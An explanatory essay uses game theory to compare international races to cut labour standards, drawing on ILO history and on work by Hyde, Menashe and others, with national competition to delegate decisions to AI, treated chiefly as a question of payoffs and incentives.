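# Races to cut labour standards and races to delegate to AI: how their strategic structures compare

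## How can one tell which game two competing countries are playing?

In a labour-standard race, better known as a race to the bottom, countries weaken worker protections, or stop enforcing them, to win trade or investment. AI delegation means giving AI systems work or decisions that people used to handle, whether in firms, government or armed forces. Countries compete here too, because one that delegates may produce more cheaply or act faster than one that does not. In either race, a country can restrain itself, by keeping the labour protection or keeping people in the role, or it can defect, by cutting the protection or delegating to AI.

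Both races can be criticised for leading countries to an outcome none of them wanted, because each would lose by stopping alone. This criticism is sometimes right. In other cases, a country would do well to stop alone, or both countries are content with where they are heading, so an agreement to stop would have no purpose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for these cases and a short test for telling them apart.

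The labour version of the complaint is more than a century old. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which made peace with Germany after the First World War, also founded the International Labour Organization (ILO), which still drafts international labour conventions. The preamble to that part of the treaty, printed in the US State Department's *Section I.—Organisation of labour*, lists proposed reforms, such as a maximum working day and an adequate living wage. It justifies pursuing them jointly on the grounds that a country that does not adopt "humane conditions of labour" makes it harder for others to improve conditions at home. The clause is still in the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*.

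George Barnes, who presented the scheme to the peace conference for the British delegation, put the argument less firmly. The US State Department's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919* (1919) records him saying that "the fear or the plea of competition" with lower-wage countries had sometimes held up reform. He declined to say whether the plea was valid, and remarked in passing that the highest-wage countries, such as America, competed rather well. The French delegate Colliard, who spoke after him, had no such reservation, and thought humane legislation could develop without suffering from economic competition only if conventions guaranteed certain minimums to workers everywhere. Hansard (1919), the record of debates in the British Parliament, includes a Commons speech of 3 July that argued forcefully that competition was growing keener and that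 low-paid countries had invaded the world's markets.

With AI, one has to separate building from delegating. Building means training more capable systems and gathering the chips and engineers to do it. Delegating means putting AI systems, whoever built them, in charge of something. A country could build a leading model and leave its officials and officers in their posts, while a country with no AI laboratory could rent a foreign model and hand it half the work of its civil service. Restraint in building means training less, whereas restraint in delegating means keeping people in their roles, so there is no reason to assume that the payoffs match. The model by the research organisation RAND discussed later concerns building.

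Several recent papers argue that delegation to AI is a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors who accept it, and that people lose control through small steps that each look sensible because they save time or money. It extends the argument to armed forces, where removing AI would endanger a nation's security. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a company that insists on strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, and perhaps uncompetitive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes "accumulated delegation", in which each transfer of authority may be reasonable but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions. These arguments concern incentives and don't measure how much a country would lose by holding back. They also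 rely heavily on market pressure between firms, so applying them to countries requires further support.

### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, with everything the player cares about already counted in. Two countries with two moves each can reach four outcomes, so each country has four payoffs:

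| | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | R | S |
| **Country defects** | T | P |

The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines them as the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the temptation to defect alone (T), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S). In the story, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. In Hyde's *A Stag Hunt Account and Defense of Transnational Labour Standards* (2004), if only one robber confesses, he goes free (T = 0) and the other serves ten years (S = −10). If both stay silent, they serve three years each (R = −3), and if both confess, they serve six (P = −6).

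A robber who confesses serves no time instead of three years if the partner stays silent, and six years instead of ten if the partner also confesses. Confessing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a move that is best whatever the other player does. Both robbers confess and serve six years each, although they would have served three each if both had stayed silent. This result is also a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only their own move. Mutual silence isn't one, because either robber could go free by confessing.

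### Three signs and five games

The robber compared T with R and then P with S, and the same two comparisons determine what any player in such a game will do. For competing countries, T − R is the gain from moving alone, when a country defects while its rival restrains. P − S is the loss from holding back alone, when it restrains while its rival defects. A third difference, R − P, doesn't affect what a country does by itself, but it measures how much better off both would be if both restrained than if both defected. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, call the three differences greed, fear and the value of exchange, and note that greed and fear here refer only to the subtractions, not to psychological states. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, use the signs of greed and fear to sort games in which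 mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Adding the sign of R − P extends the classification to the game in which it does not.

| Game | T − R | P − S | R − P | What each country does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | + | + | + | Defects in every case, to the regret of both |
| Assurance game | − | + | + | Does what it expects the rival to do |
| Chicken | + | − | + | Does the opposite of what it expects the rival to do |
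| Harmony | − | − | + | Restrains in every case |
| Deadlock | + | + | − | Defects in every case, without regret |

Three plus signs give the chain T > R > P > S, which is the textbook definition of the prisoner's dilemma. (Three more combinations are possible on paper. All have a minus in the last column, so a treaty of mutual restraint would leave both countries worse off than mutual defection.)

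The assurance game is also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, as *Social dilemma for 30 years* notes. The stag comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring one down only if every man keeps his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In Hyde's version, a share of the stag is worth 2, a hare is worth 1, and a man who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium because nobody has a reason to leave a hunt that everyone else has joined. Mutual defection is another, because a man who waits alone gets nothing. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they believe about each other, so suspicion alone can lead them to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player needs to know only their own payoffs to defect.

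In chicken, also called hawk-dove, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants to hold course if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't. In equilibrium, only one side gives way. In a race between countries with this structure, each country would like to defect first, but if its rival has already defected, it would rather accept the disadvantage than defect too.

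Harmony and deadlock get less attention, mostly because there is little to work out. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) illustrates harmony with convinced free traders, who think open markets are best for their own country whatever others do and therefore need no trade agreement to keep markets open. His example of deadlock is an arms race in which the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer racing to arms control. He repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts invoke the prisoner's dilemma too quickly. An observer should first check whether parties in conflict have any common interest, and whether parties that cooperate were tempted to defect.

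That warning applies to the phrase "dominant unilateral gains", which suggests a country that profits from defecting whatever its rival does. The phrase fits both the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. The first two signs are the same in both games, so countries behave the same way in both, and someone watching two governments strip away labour protections year after year could not tell which game they were in. Only the sign of R − P differs. If it is positive, each country would give up its own defection in exchange for the other's, so a bargain is possible, though each will still be tempted to cheat. If it is negative, the treaty would make both worse off by their own reckoning, and inspection or trust-building cannot help.

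The 1919 preamble describes a country that wants to improve conditions but is held back by bad conditions elsewhere. On the natural reading, P − S and R − P are both positive for that country. The preamble leaves open the sign of T − R, which is whether a country would gain by cutting its standards while all others kept theirs. That sign distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. The claims about AI and competitive disadvantage have the same gap, because they are mostly about the disadvantage of refusing to delegate when others already have. Barnes's aside about America casts doubt on the sign of P − S. If high-wage countries compete perfectly well, P − S might be negative, and the plea of competition would be an excuse.

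### One set of accounts for both races

Signs are easy to assert. To argue about them one has to know what goes into the payoffs, and it helps to keep the same accounts for both races. The scheme below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. It has five entries:

- b is the direct gain from defecting, such as lower production costs, which a country collects whatever its rival does.
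- h is the domestic harm, the part of the damage that falls on the defecting country's own people.
- g is what a defecting country wins from a rival that restrains, for example orders and factories that move across the border.
- l is what a restraining country loses to a rival that defects.
- s is a shared harm that hits both countries as soon as either of them defects.

Set the payoff from mutual restraint at zero, so that R = 0. A country that defects alone collects b and g and suffers h and s, which gives T = b − h + g − s. The country left behind loses l and suffers the shared harm too, so S = −l − s. If both defect, neither has an edge over the other, g and l drop out, and P = b − h − s. Subtracting gives the three differences:

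- T − R = b − h + g − s
- P − S = b − h + l
- R − P = h + s − b

The shared harm, s, appears in the first and third lines but cancels out of the second, because once the rival has defected, a country suffers the same shared harm whether or not it holds back. A large enough s can therefore remove the temptation to defect first and turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it can never give a country a reason to go on restraining alone. This assumes that the first defection does all the shared damage. If the second adds more, part of s remains in the second line.

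If none of the five entries is negative and there are no ties, the scheme produces exactly the five games in the table. If R − P is negative, then b is greater than h + s, so the other two differences must be positive and the game is deadlock.

For labour, take b = 2, h = 5 and s = 0. Cheaper labour is worth 2 to the country, the damage to its workers and their families costs it 5, and nothing spills over onto the rival except through competition, which g and l already count. Cutting protections is thus a losing move on domestic grounds, by 3. Any reason to do it has to come from the rival, and g and l decide everything:

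| g | l | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −4 | Assurance game |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | Chicken |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | Harmony |

When g and l are both 4, a country that cuts standards alone wins enough business to outweigh the damage at home and ends at 1. Its rival falls to −4 but can improve that to −3 by cutting too. Both countries then end at −3, having started from 0. If g is 1 instead, a country that cuts alone ends at −2, so neither would cut first. Each would still cut if the other did, since −3 is better than −4, so the outcome depends on how confident each is that the other will hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of doing the same.

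In this scheme, the dispute over which game the countries are playing is about whether g is larger or smaller than the net domestic cost of 3. If the cutter's gain comes entirely from the other country's loss, then g equals l, so when s is zero the first two signs always agree and an assurance game cannot arise. Anyone who reads the labour race as an assurance game must therefore think either that the country left behind loses more than the first mover gains, or that there is some shared harm. The first is plausible, because a factory that closes leaves unemployed people and a poorer town, while much of the profit in the country where it reopens may go to foreign owners. But that claim needs evidence. Hyde favours the assurance game for at least some standards, while Menashe (2020), in *The Race to the Bottom Revisited*, finds uses for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and hawk-dove.

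Two real countries will seldom have the same payoffs, and one country's temptation to cut can be enough to make both cut. Suppose that l is 4 for both, but g is 4 for country A and only 1 for country B. A has a dominant strategy and cuts. B would not have cut first, but it can foresee that A will cut, and it prefers −3 to −4, so it cuts too. Both end up with −3, as they would if both had been in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma because the result depends on B knowing A's payoffs and knowing that A is rational. Each country's signs come from its own payoffs, so the test never requires comparing A's payoffs with B's.

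Signs also don't show size. Multiplying g and l by ten in the first row of the table leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 37, S at −40 and P still at −3. If the countries meet only once, the theory predicts the same behaviour as before. But the temptation to cheat has grown from 1 to 37, while the benefit of keeping an agreement is still 3. Kitts and colleagues cite an index by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport that measures this, (R − P) divided by (T − S), which falls towards zero as temptation and fear grow relative to the value of cooperating. It is 0.6 for the original numbers and about 0.04 for the enlarged ones.

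### Whose payoffs are they?

Treating a country as a single player is a simplification. Menashe points out that a state consists of many actors with many objectives, and the payoffs that drive a decision belong to whoever makes it. *Trust, Regulation and Trade* (von Arnim, Tröster and Raza, 2024) gives an example. It models the race to the bottom as a prisoner's dilemma in national income, in which two countries on the regulatory "high road" get 3 each, two on the low road get 2 each, and a country that takes the low road alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. It models a trade war with the same numbers, but the payoffs are votes for the officials in charge of trade policy. In the textbook account that the paper adapts, free trade would be better for the economy even if the other country stayed protectionist. The trade war would therefore not be a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs were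 national income, but it is one in votes because officials lose votes by opening the market.

Hyde's argument assumes that countries gain in the long run from keeping labour standards. He concedes in a footnote that it fails for rulers who live by skimming money off current foreign investment and would suffer if any of it left. To see what happens then, suppose a minister in the first row of the table feels only 1 of the 5 units of harm, because the rest falls on factory workers whose votes he does not need. With h = 1, the formulas give him payoffs of T = 5, P = 1, R = 0 and S = −4. He is in deadlock and prefers both countries cutting standards to both keeping them, while the people he governs are in a prisoner's dilemma and would be better off with a treaty. If his counterpart abroad has the same preferences, neither has a reason to negotiate one.

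Delegation to AI can split gain and harm in a similar way. A firm that replaces its analysts with AI keeps the savings and may win some customers, while the gradual weakening of institutions described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* barely shows up in its accounts or those of any other single decision-maker. Within one government, a general who gets faster planning and a labour minister who has to pay the redundant planners may assign different payoffs to the same choices, and the game the country plays will depend on which of them decides.

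## Is a race to cut labour protections a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Social scientists usually model this kind of competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Alan Hyde, a labour lawyer at Rutgers University, thinks an assurance game fits labour standards better. In his view, a government that could count on its rivals to keep their protections would have no good reason to cut its own, which would make T − R negative.

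### Child labour as a stag hunt

Hyde's main example is child labour in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. He argues that all three would be better off in the long run if every child went to school, because schooling builds skills, attracts more and better investment, and leaves the factory jobs to unemployed adults. But if India and Pakistan ended child labour and Bangladesh did not, some foreign investors would go to Bangladesh for its child workers, although Bangladesh's own future also depends on schooling. A country that expects its neighbours to keep using child labour therefore has little reason to end it first. The three countries can settle in either of two equilibria, with children working in all of them or in none.

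For the payoffs, Hyde uses a two-player stag hunt. With restraint in place of the stag, and the row country's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Rival ends child labour | Rival keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Country ends child labour** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Country keeps it** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country with these payoffs will end child labour if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. It needs this confidence in its rival, but no threat or reward.

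Hyde's stag hunt argument assumes that the hare, the gain from cutting standards, is small. He describes this gain as short-term, and the investment that follows low standards as "not particularly nutritious but passing within reach". He relies on studies that found no general flow of trade or investment towards countries with weak standards. He also calls his payoffs "crude and ad hoc" and hoped to specify them better later. Restating the argument in *Getting China into the Game* (2022), he admitted that calling the stag hunt his "model" felt self-aggrandising, since he uses it as a thought experiment and a metaphor.

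The idea is much older than game theory. Hyde quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1832 that everybody would gain if everybody refrained from employing children, but that no individual had an interest in refraining "unless he has some security that others will do so too". That condition makes this an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma such security would not give anyone a reason to refrain. The word "assurance" comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Hyde credits Sen, in a 1967 article, and the philosopher David Lewis, in a book, with first noticing that Rousseau's hunters could be treated as players in a formal game.

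Hyde admits exceptions, including rulers who live off current investment and countries so poor that people would starve if they gave up immediate gains to wait for the larger gains from cooperation. He says these poor countries gain nothing from cooperating, so their game is "a Prisoner's Dilemma or something else". But players in a prisoner's dilemma do gain from mutual cooperation, so the game must be something else, such as deadlock.

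### Does a small hare make an assurance game?

Hyde's matrix does not quite match his example. It sets T and P both at 1 because a hunter catches the same hare whatever the others do. But Bangladesh benefits from child labour because India and Pakistan have given it up, and if all three countries offered child workers, they would have to share the investors. In the earlier notation, and with no shared harm, the matrix sets l at 2 and g at 0, so a country that ends child labour alone loses 2 and its rival gains none of it.

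Suppose, for example, that foreign buyers have orders worth 12 to place among the three countries. They split the orders equally among all three if the countries have the same policy, and otherwise equally among those that allow child labour. A country that allows it receives 12 instead of 4 if both neighbours forbid it, 6 instead of nothing if one neighbour allows it, and 4 instead of nothing if both do. The gain from allowing child labour therefore shrinks from 8 to 6 to 4 as more neighbours allow it, whereas in an assurance game it has to grow.

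The damage child labour does at home then determines which game the countries play, though no level of damage produces Hyde's game. If the damage is 3, all three countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 5, each would allow child labour unless both neighbours already did, which is a three-player form of chicken. If it is 9, each forbids child labour whatever the others do.

Something else has to make the lone cutter's gain (g) smaller than the lone holdout's loss (l), such as unemployment from a closed factory. Boycotts could also do this, if they are easier to organise against the only country that still allows child labour than against three countries at once. Either could turn the game into a stag hunt, but neither follows from the hare being small. Evidence that investors do not seek out low standards is a reason to lower the estimates of both g and l. If both are low enough, the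 game is harmony, and Bangladesh could end child labour without other countries agreeing to do the same.

According to Hyde's later article, a government might still hesitate because it fears a short-term disadvantage or because it is too weak to confront powerful people at home who profit from child labour. The fear makes sense if the short-term loss would be large, but if the fear is mistaken, better information might help as much as a treaty. A promise from India would help a weak government in Bangladesh only if it gave reformers there an argument against their opponents.

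### Davidov's objection

The labour lawyer Guy Davidov disputed the premise in *Comment on Alan Hyde* (2009), arguing that child labour could in some cases give developing countries a comparative advantage by making them relatively cheap producers of certain goods. As Menashe summarises his reasoning, a poor country that competes with a rich one for investment can often attract it only by lowering its labour costs. If the poor country toughens its standards as the rich one has done, Davidov writes, it "will not enjoy any piece of the investment". The rich country gets the investment and keeps its high standards. The poor country therefore does better by keeping its standards low while the rich country's are high than by matching them (T > R), and Menashe concludes that this brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

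Hyde and Davidov disagree partly because they consider different rivals. Hyde's example has three poor neighbouring countries that could all offer the same cheap labour, so none needs child labour to match the others once they have given it up. Davidov's example has a poor country competing with a rich one.

Menashe could perhaps have taken the objection further. If equal standards leave the poor country with no investment, it may prefer that both countries cut their standards. R − P would then be negative for the poor country, which would be in deadlock and would have no reason to sign a treaty of equal standards without compensation. The rich country might sincerely regard the same treaty as a fair exchange.

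### Menashe's three models

Maayan Menashe, who wrote her article at the University of Cambridge, declines to choose. She says that the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and hawk-dove each capture something about the labour race and that none is the uniquely correct description. (Hyde wrote two years later that nobody had modelled the system with a game other than his.) Menashe gives both players the same payoffs in each matrix:

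| Menashe's model | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hawk-dove | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

She counts fewer working children and, later, higher productivity among the benefits of keeping labour protections. A country that cuts protections gains investment and exports at the expense of countries that do not, but she thinks it too would have done better in the long run if all had cooperated. If every country cuts them, even the first to do so lose their advantage.

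Hawk-dove, or chicken, is relevant because countries differ. Menashe argues that a labour standard's payoff depends on the country's level of development as well as on the standard itself. Rich countries can expect large benefits from very protective laws, while poor ones might gain by cutting even fairly basic protections. In hawk-dove, a weak player would lose more by fighting than by giving way, so it learns to play dove while the strong player learns to play hawk, and the result is stable and very unequal.

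This model has a problem as an explanation of why standards differ. If playing hawk means cutting protections, the model predicts that strong countries will cut and weak ones will hold back, but Menashe expects poor countries to be the ones with a reason to cut. Her examples of hawkish behaviour come from trade policy. She cites the economist Joseph Stiglitz's claim that rich countries' tariffs on poor countries' goods are four times as high as their tariffs on one another's. Those tariffs are part of a contest over access to markets, which rich countries do seem to be winning.

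Her observations allow a simpler explanation of the difference in standards. She notes that rich countries specialise in goods that take a lot of capital and relatively little labour, so cheap labour elsewhere may hurt them less. For such a country, l is small and the damage from cutting is large, so it keeps its protections whatever others do. For a poor country that sells little besides labour, g and l may both exceed the damage, in which case it cuts whatever others do. The rich country is then in a harmony game and defecting is dominant for the poor one, so their standards stay different without either playing hawk.

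### Does it matter which of the first two games it is?

Menashe says that choosing between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt does not help solve the problem, because countries need to trust each other in both games. She has a point when every country has already cut its protections, since a government that restores them alone loses in either game. Cooperation is also difficult in the stag hunt. With her payoffs, a country should show restraint only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If cooperation requires two rivals who decide independently, the country must be about 82 per cent sure of each.

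Trusting a rival to show restraint gives a government reason to do the same in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Menashe proposes that ILO conventions act as a "correlating device", a public signal that recommends a move to every player. Suppose a convention recommends restraint and a government fully expects its rival to follow it. In Menashe's stag hunt, the government gets 3 by following the convention too and 2 by ignoring it. In her prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs are reversed, so the more the government trusts its rival, the surer it can be of gaining by cheating. A signal alone, however clear, therefore cannot sustain restraint in a single round of that game.

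To make the convention work in the prisoner's dilemma, Menashe has to add repeated dealings between the countries or let the institution change their payoffs. With her numbers, a penalty of more than 1 on any country that cuts would be enough. In the stag hunt, countries that already trust each other need no penalty. Hyde also draws this distinction, and thinks sanctions might help countries reach the better equilibrium by reassuring them about one another, but that harsh or arbitrary ones could destroy the trust it depends on. Governments that mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt may therefore write a treaty that provides for reporting and consultation but doesn't stop them from cheating.

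### Do countries restrain when their rivals do?

If governments are in an assurance game, they should become more willing to accept a standard as more of their rivals accept it. Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*, looked for this pattern in 97 countries between 1950 and 1992. They studied four ILO conventions, on the right to organise, forced labour, discrimination and the minimum working age. For each, they estimated how likely a country that had not yet ratified was to do so in a given year. They grouped countries in three alternative ways, by main type of export, level of development and region, and counted how many others in a country's group had ratified before it.

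For the conventions on organising and forced labour, each additional ratification in a country's group made that country more likely to ratify, though by less each time. This held for all three groupings, even after allowing for the general rise in ratifications over time. Income, openness to trade, education and political freedom explained almost nothing, but the type of legal system mattered. Chau and Kanbur interpret the result as support for "strategic complementarity", meaning that a standard benefits a country more when more of the others have adopted it.

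They found no such effect for discrimination or the minimum age. Hyde cites other versions of their study as support for his model but does not mention this exception, although the minimum age convention is the one closest to his example. The minimum age result may be partly due to limited data. Few countries ratified that convention in its early decades, and ratifications surged only after the period studied, with 46 between 1997 and 2001.

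Even for the two conventions where countries followed their peers, the pattern fits more than one game. In the accounts used earlier, a rival's restraint makes restraint more attractive whenever l + s is greater than g. All assurance games satisfy this condition, but so do some prisoner's dilemmas. Chau and Kanbur also suggest that as more countries sign, each may think its own violations are less likely to be discovered. A government could therefore follow its peers because it expects to be able to cheat.

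### The conditional ratifications of the Hours Convention

Some governments in the 1920s stated their conditions in writing. At the ILO's first conference, in Washington in 1919, delegates adopted a convention that limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Several countries then ratified it on condition that their rivals did the same. Hansard (1925) gives the dates for Austria, Italy and Latvia, and Hansard (1938) gives the terms:

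| Country | Date of ratification | Whose ratification it required |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 12 June 1924 | The chief industrial states of Europe in the ILO, and neighbours with which Austria had economic relations |
| Italy | 6 October 1924 | Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Switzerland |
| Latvia | 15 August 1925 | Three states of chief industrial importance |
| France | By November 1930 | Germany and Great Britain |

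Spain had also ratified conditionally by then, according to Hansard (1930), but was on the unconditional list by 1938.

An MP complained in Hansard (1926) that Britain's failure to ratify had held other countries back and had discouraged those that did ratify from putting the convention into practice. At a conference in London that year, the labour ministers of Britain, France, Belgium, Germany and Italy agreed on how to interpret the text, but in December the British government still had not decided whether to ratify. An opposition speaker in Hansard (1928) said that the government had decided to scrap the convention. Neither Britain nor Germany was among the ratifying countries in 1938, so the Italian and French conditions remained unmet. The 1926 MP said British ministers' main excuse had been the difficulty of fitting railway and transport workers into a 48-hour week, a problem that has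 little to do with foreign competition.

Offers to ratify only if others do seem to reflect assurance preferences. A government in a harmony game would ratify without waiting for others, and one in a deadlock game would not want others to ratify at all. A government in an assurance game wants to restrain itself only if others do too, and conditional ratification lets it do this.

A government in a prisoner's dilemma would also favour conditional ratification. If ratification is binding, the condition ensures that the government will never restrain alone, but the government also gives up the chance to defect alone. The remaining outcomes are mutual restraint and mutual defection, and mutual restraint is better in both games. The offer therefore shows that P − S and R − P are positive, but it doesn't show the sign of T − R.

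Because enforcement was weak, conditional ratification is some further evidence for an assurance game, though not much. Chau and Kanbur note that ILO members have very rarely faced sanctions for breaking conventions. A government that planned to cheat could have ratified at once and ignored the text, with little fear of being bound alone. A government that attached a condition probably expected to comply. It was also prepared to rely on its rivals' promises, which nobody could easily enforce either.

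The offers could also have been cheap talk, game theorists' term for messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. A government that disliked the 48-hour week could have pleased its trade unions by ratifying on condition that a particular rival did too, chosen a rival that was unlikely to ratify, and blamed it for the delay. We can tell whether an offer was sincere by looking at what the government did about working hours while it waited.

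A document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives quotes the French rapporteur, Chabrun, as saying that France was already applying the convention. The document explains the condition France attached to its ratification as a way to give German workers' organisations a powerful argument to use on their employers and government. If so, France had already restrained itself and was using the condition to put pressure on Germany, rather than waiting for assurance before acting. Belgium, which bordered both countries, ratified without any condition.

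### Matches, buildings and wages

Governments facing much the same rivals also treated different standards differently. Zandvliet (2019), in *Trade, investment and labour*, describes a 1906 conference in Bern that produced two labour conventions. One prohibited night work by women, with an exemption for small manufacturers, and every participating state signed it. The other banned white phosphorus from matches, because it destroyed the body tissue of the workers who made them. Japan, a major producer, stayed away and signalled that it would not ratify. Five states then refused to sign, and Britain would sign only if all the others did. Seven of the fourteen states represented eventually signed. The phosphorus convention also banned imports of such matches, so a country that kept using phosphorus could not sell them to the signatories. This reduced both what that country gained by using phosphorus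 and what the signatories lost by giving it up.

Some countries had already banned white phosphorus on their own. Zandvliet finds the same pattern in other nineteenth-century labour laws, which spread across Europe while trade was becoming cheaper. The first laws dealt with abuses so serious that the public would not wait for international action. Governments worried more about their competitors when they moved on to less serious abuses. In terms of payoffs, the worst abuses did so much domestic harm that no likely gain in trade could outweigh it.

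Hyde has also come to distinguish between standards. In *The International Labor Organization in the Stag Hunt for Global Labor Rights* (2009), he urged the ILO to concentrate on the very low standards that give countries no comparative advantage. By 2022 he included forced labour, child labour and unsafe buildings among these. He points to a 2021 safety accord for garment factories, drafted with Bangladesh in mind, in which clothing brands and global unions promised to apply the same terms in at least one other country. This promise suits an assurance game because it would give Bangladesh less reason to fear that enforcing building safety would send its customers elsewhere.

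Low wages fall on the other side of Hyde's distinction. Bangladesh exported $12,000 worth of garments in 1978 and about $20 billion a year by the time Hyde wrote, when its wages were a quarter of China's. He sees low wages as the only reason for the industry to be there, and credits its growth with a large fall in poverty. A pact that raised Bangladeshi wages to the level of richer competitors could leave the country worse off even if everyone kept to it. If so, Bangladesh would be in a deadlock game with them.

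Low-wage exporters may be playing a different game with one another. Hyde mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Shelley Marshall for groups of neighbouring countries to negotiate regional wage floors, and he expects trust to hold such small groups together. If all the members raised wages, buyers would have fewer cheap places to go, and each member might gain. But a member that then paid slightly less than the others could win their orders. The same country could therefore be in deadlock with its rich rivals and in a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours over the same standard.

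## How much does a country gain by weakening labour protections alone?

In their matrices, Hyde and Menashe assume how much business a country would win by undercutting its neighbours' labour standards and how much doing so would harm it at home. Economists have tried to derive these amounts from models in which governments set labour standards and companies decide where to produce, and have looked for evidence of them in data. In one of these models, opening a country to trade makes its standards stricter, contrary to the usual complaint that trade weakens them.

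### Who pays for better working conditions?

*Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) describes a product made through many separate tasks, each done in the country that can do it most cheaply. Better working conditions, such as cooler workrooms, longer breaks and safer equipment, increase the labour each task takes. But workers value these conditions, so employers competing for workers offer the mix of pay and conditions that attracts them at the lowest cost.

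In a country without foreign trade, workers pay for better working conditions in full through lower wages. If better conditions raise the labour needed for every task by 10 per cent, real wages fall by about 10 per cent. Employers already offer the mix of wages and conditions that workers would choose for the same total cost, so a government that cares about its citizens has no reason to change it.

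Trade raises incomes, and better-paid workers want to spend part of the increase on better conditions. Trade also lets a country pass some of the cost of its standards on to foreign consumers. When its rules make each task take more labour, the country in effect has less labour to sell, which raises the price of that labour and of the products it makes. A government that counts only its own citizens' welfare will therefore set stricter standards than employers would.

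The model's wage equation implies that each of N equal countries that are good at different tasks can pass on a share (1 − 1/N) / σ of the cost. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one country's labour with another's. If σ is 4, a 1 per cent rise in one country's relative wage makes producers use about 4 per cent less of its labour relative to other labour. A country with one trading partner then passes on 12.5 per cent of the cost, and a country with nine partners passes on 22.5 per cent. The share grows with the number of partners because the country buys a smaller share of the product itself, and so bears less of the price increase it causes.

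In this model the standards employers offer are efficient, so governments' stricter standards are too strict for the world as a whole. Suppose that two equal countries have each tightened their standards slightly beyond what employers offer, and that defecting means going back. Defecting makes a country worse off, whatever the other does, because it gives up a benefit that foreigners were partly paying for. But if both defect, both end up better off than if neither had. T − R, P − S and R − P are therefore all negative, which is one of the combinations left out of the earlier table of games. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the labels "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Both countries keep their protections, although a treaty to loosen them would make both better off.

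### Exporters that sell the same work

Competition still lowers standards when the competitors are alike. Im and McLaren show this in a model where one rich country, the North, can place tasks in any of several Southern countries whose workers are perfect substitutes. The share of the cost of its rules that a Southern country passes on equals the North's share of production divided by σ and by the number of Southern countries. If the North accounts for 80 per cent of production and σ is still 4, a single Southern country passes on 20 per cent of the cost. If there are ten, each passes on only 2 per cent, because buyers can get the same work from another Southern country.

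Each new Southern competitor also pushes wages down, and poorer workers want to give up less of their pay for better conditions. As the number of competitors grows, standards fall towards the level that these countries would have had without trade, but they stay above it.

The formula also implies that the ten Southern countries have a reason to make a pact. If they all tightened their rules together, they would pass on 20 per cent of the cost to Northern consumers, as a single Southern country would, and each would be better off than under the standards it chose alone. But each would do better still by loosening its own rules while the other nine kept theirs, so the exporters face a prisoner's dilemma. The North would prefer that they not make the pact, because its consumers would bear part of the cost. A rule can therefore be laxer than is best for the exporters as a group and still be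 stricter than is best for the world.

Im and McLaren cite some evidence that similarity matters. When South Korea raised its minimum wage sharply in 2017 and 2018, Korean companies with foreign subsidiaries cut staff at home and moved some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries in East Asia. Mexico faced two opposite pressures within a few years. On this theory, the North American Free Trade Agreement should have improved Mexico's labour standards by tying it more closely to the United States, and China's entry into the world economy should have worsened them by adding a close competitor. Im and McLaren concede that nobody can prove causation in such a case. In *Racing to the bottom*, Chan and Ross also argue that labour-intensive manufacturing makes poor countries compete with one another.

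Chau and Kanbur (2006), in *The Race to the Bottom, from the Bottom*, model poor exporters of different sizes competing to sell to rich countries. A large exporter has more reason to tighten its standards than a small one, because its higher costs raise the price foreign consumers pay. A small exporter can't affect the price and has to bear the cost itself. Whether standards collapse depends on the relative sizes of the large exporters, the small exporters' combined market share, and the shape of demand in the rich countries. Demand also determines whether one exporter's stricter standards encourage another to tighten or loosen its own. In an earlier version with the same title, Chau and Kanbur (2000) called a race among poor exporters "possible but not inevitable" and found that rich countries' tariffs undermine poor countries' standards.

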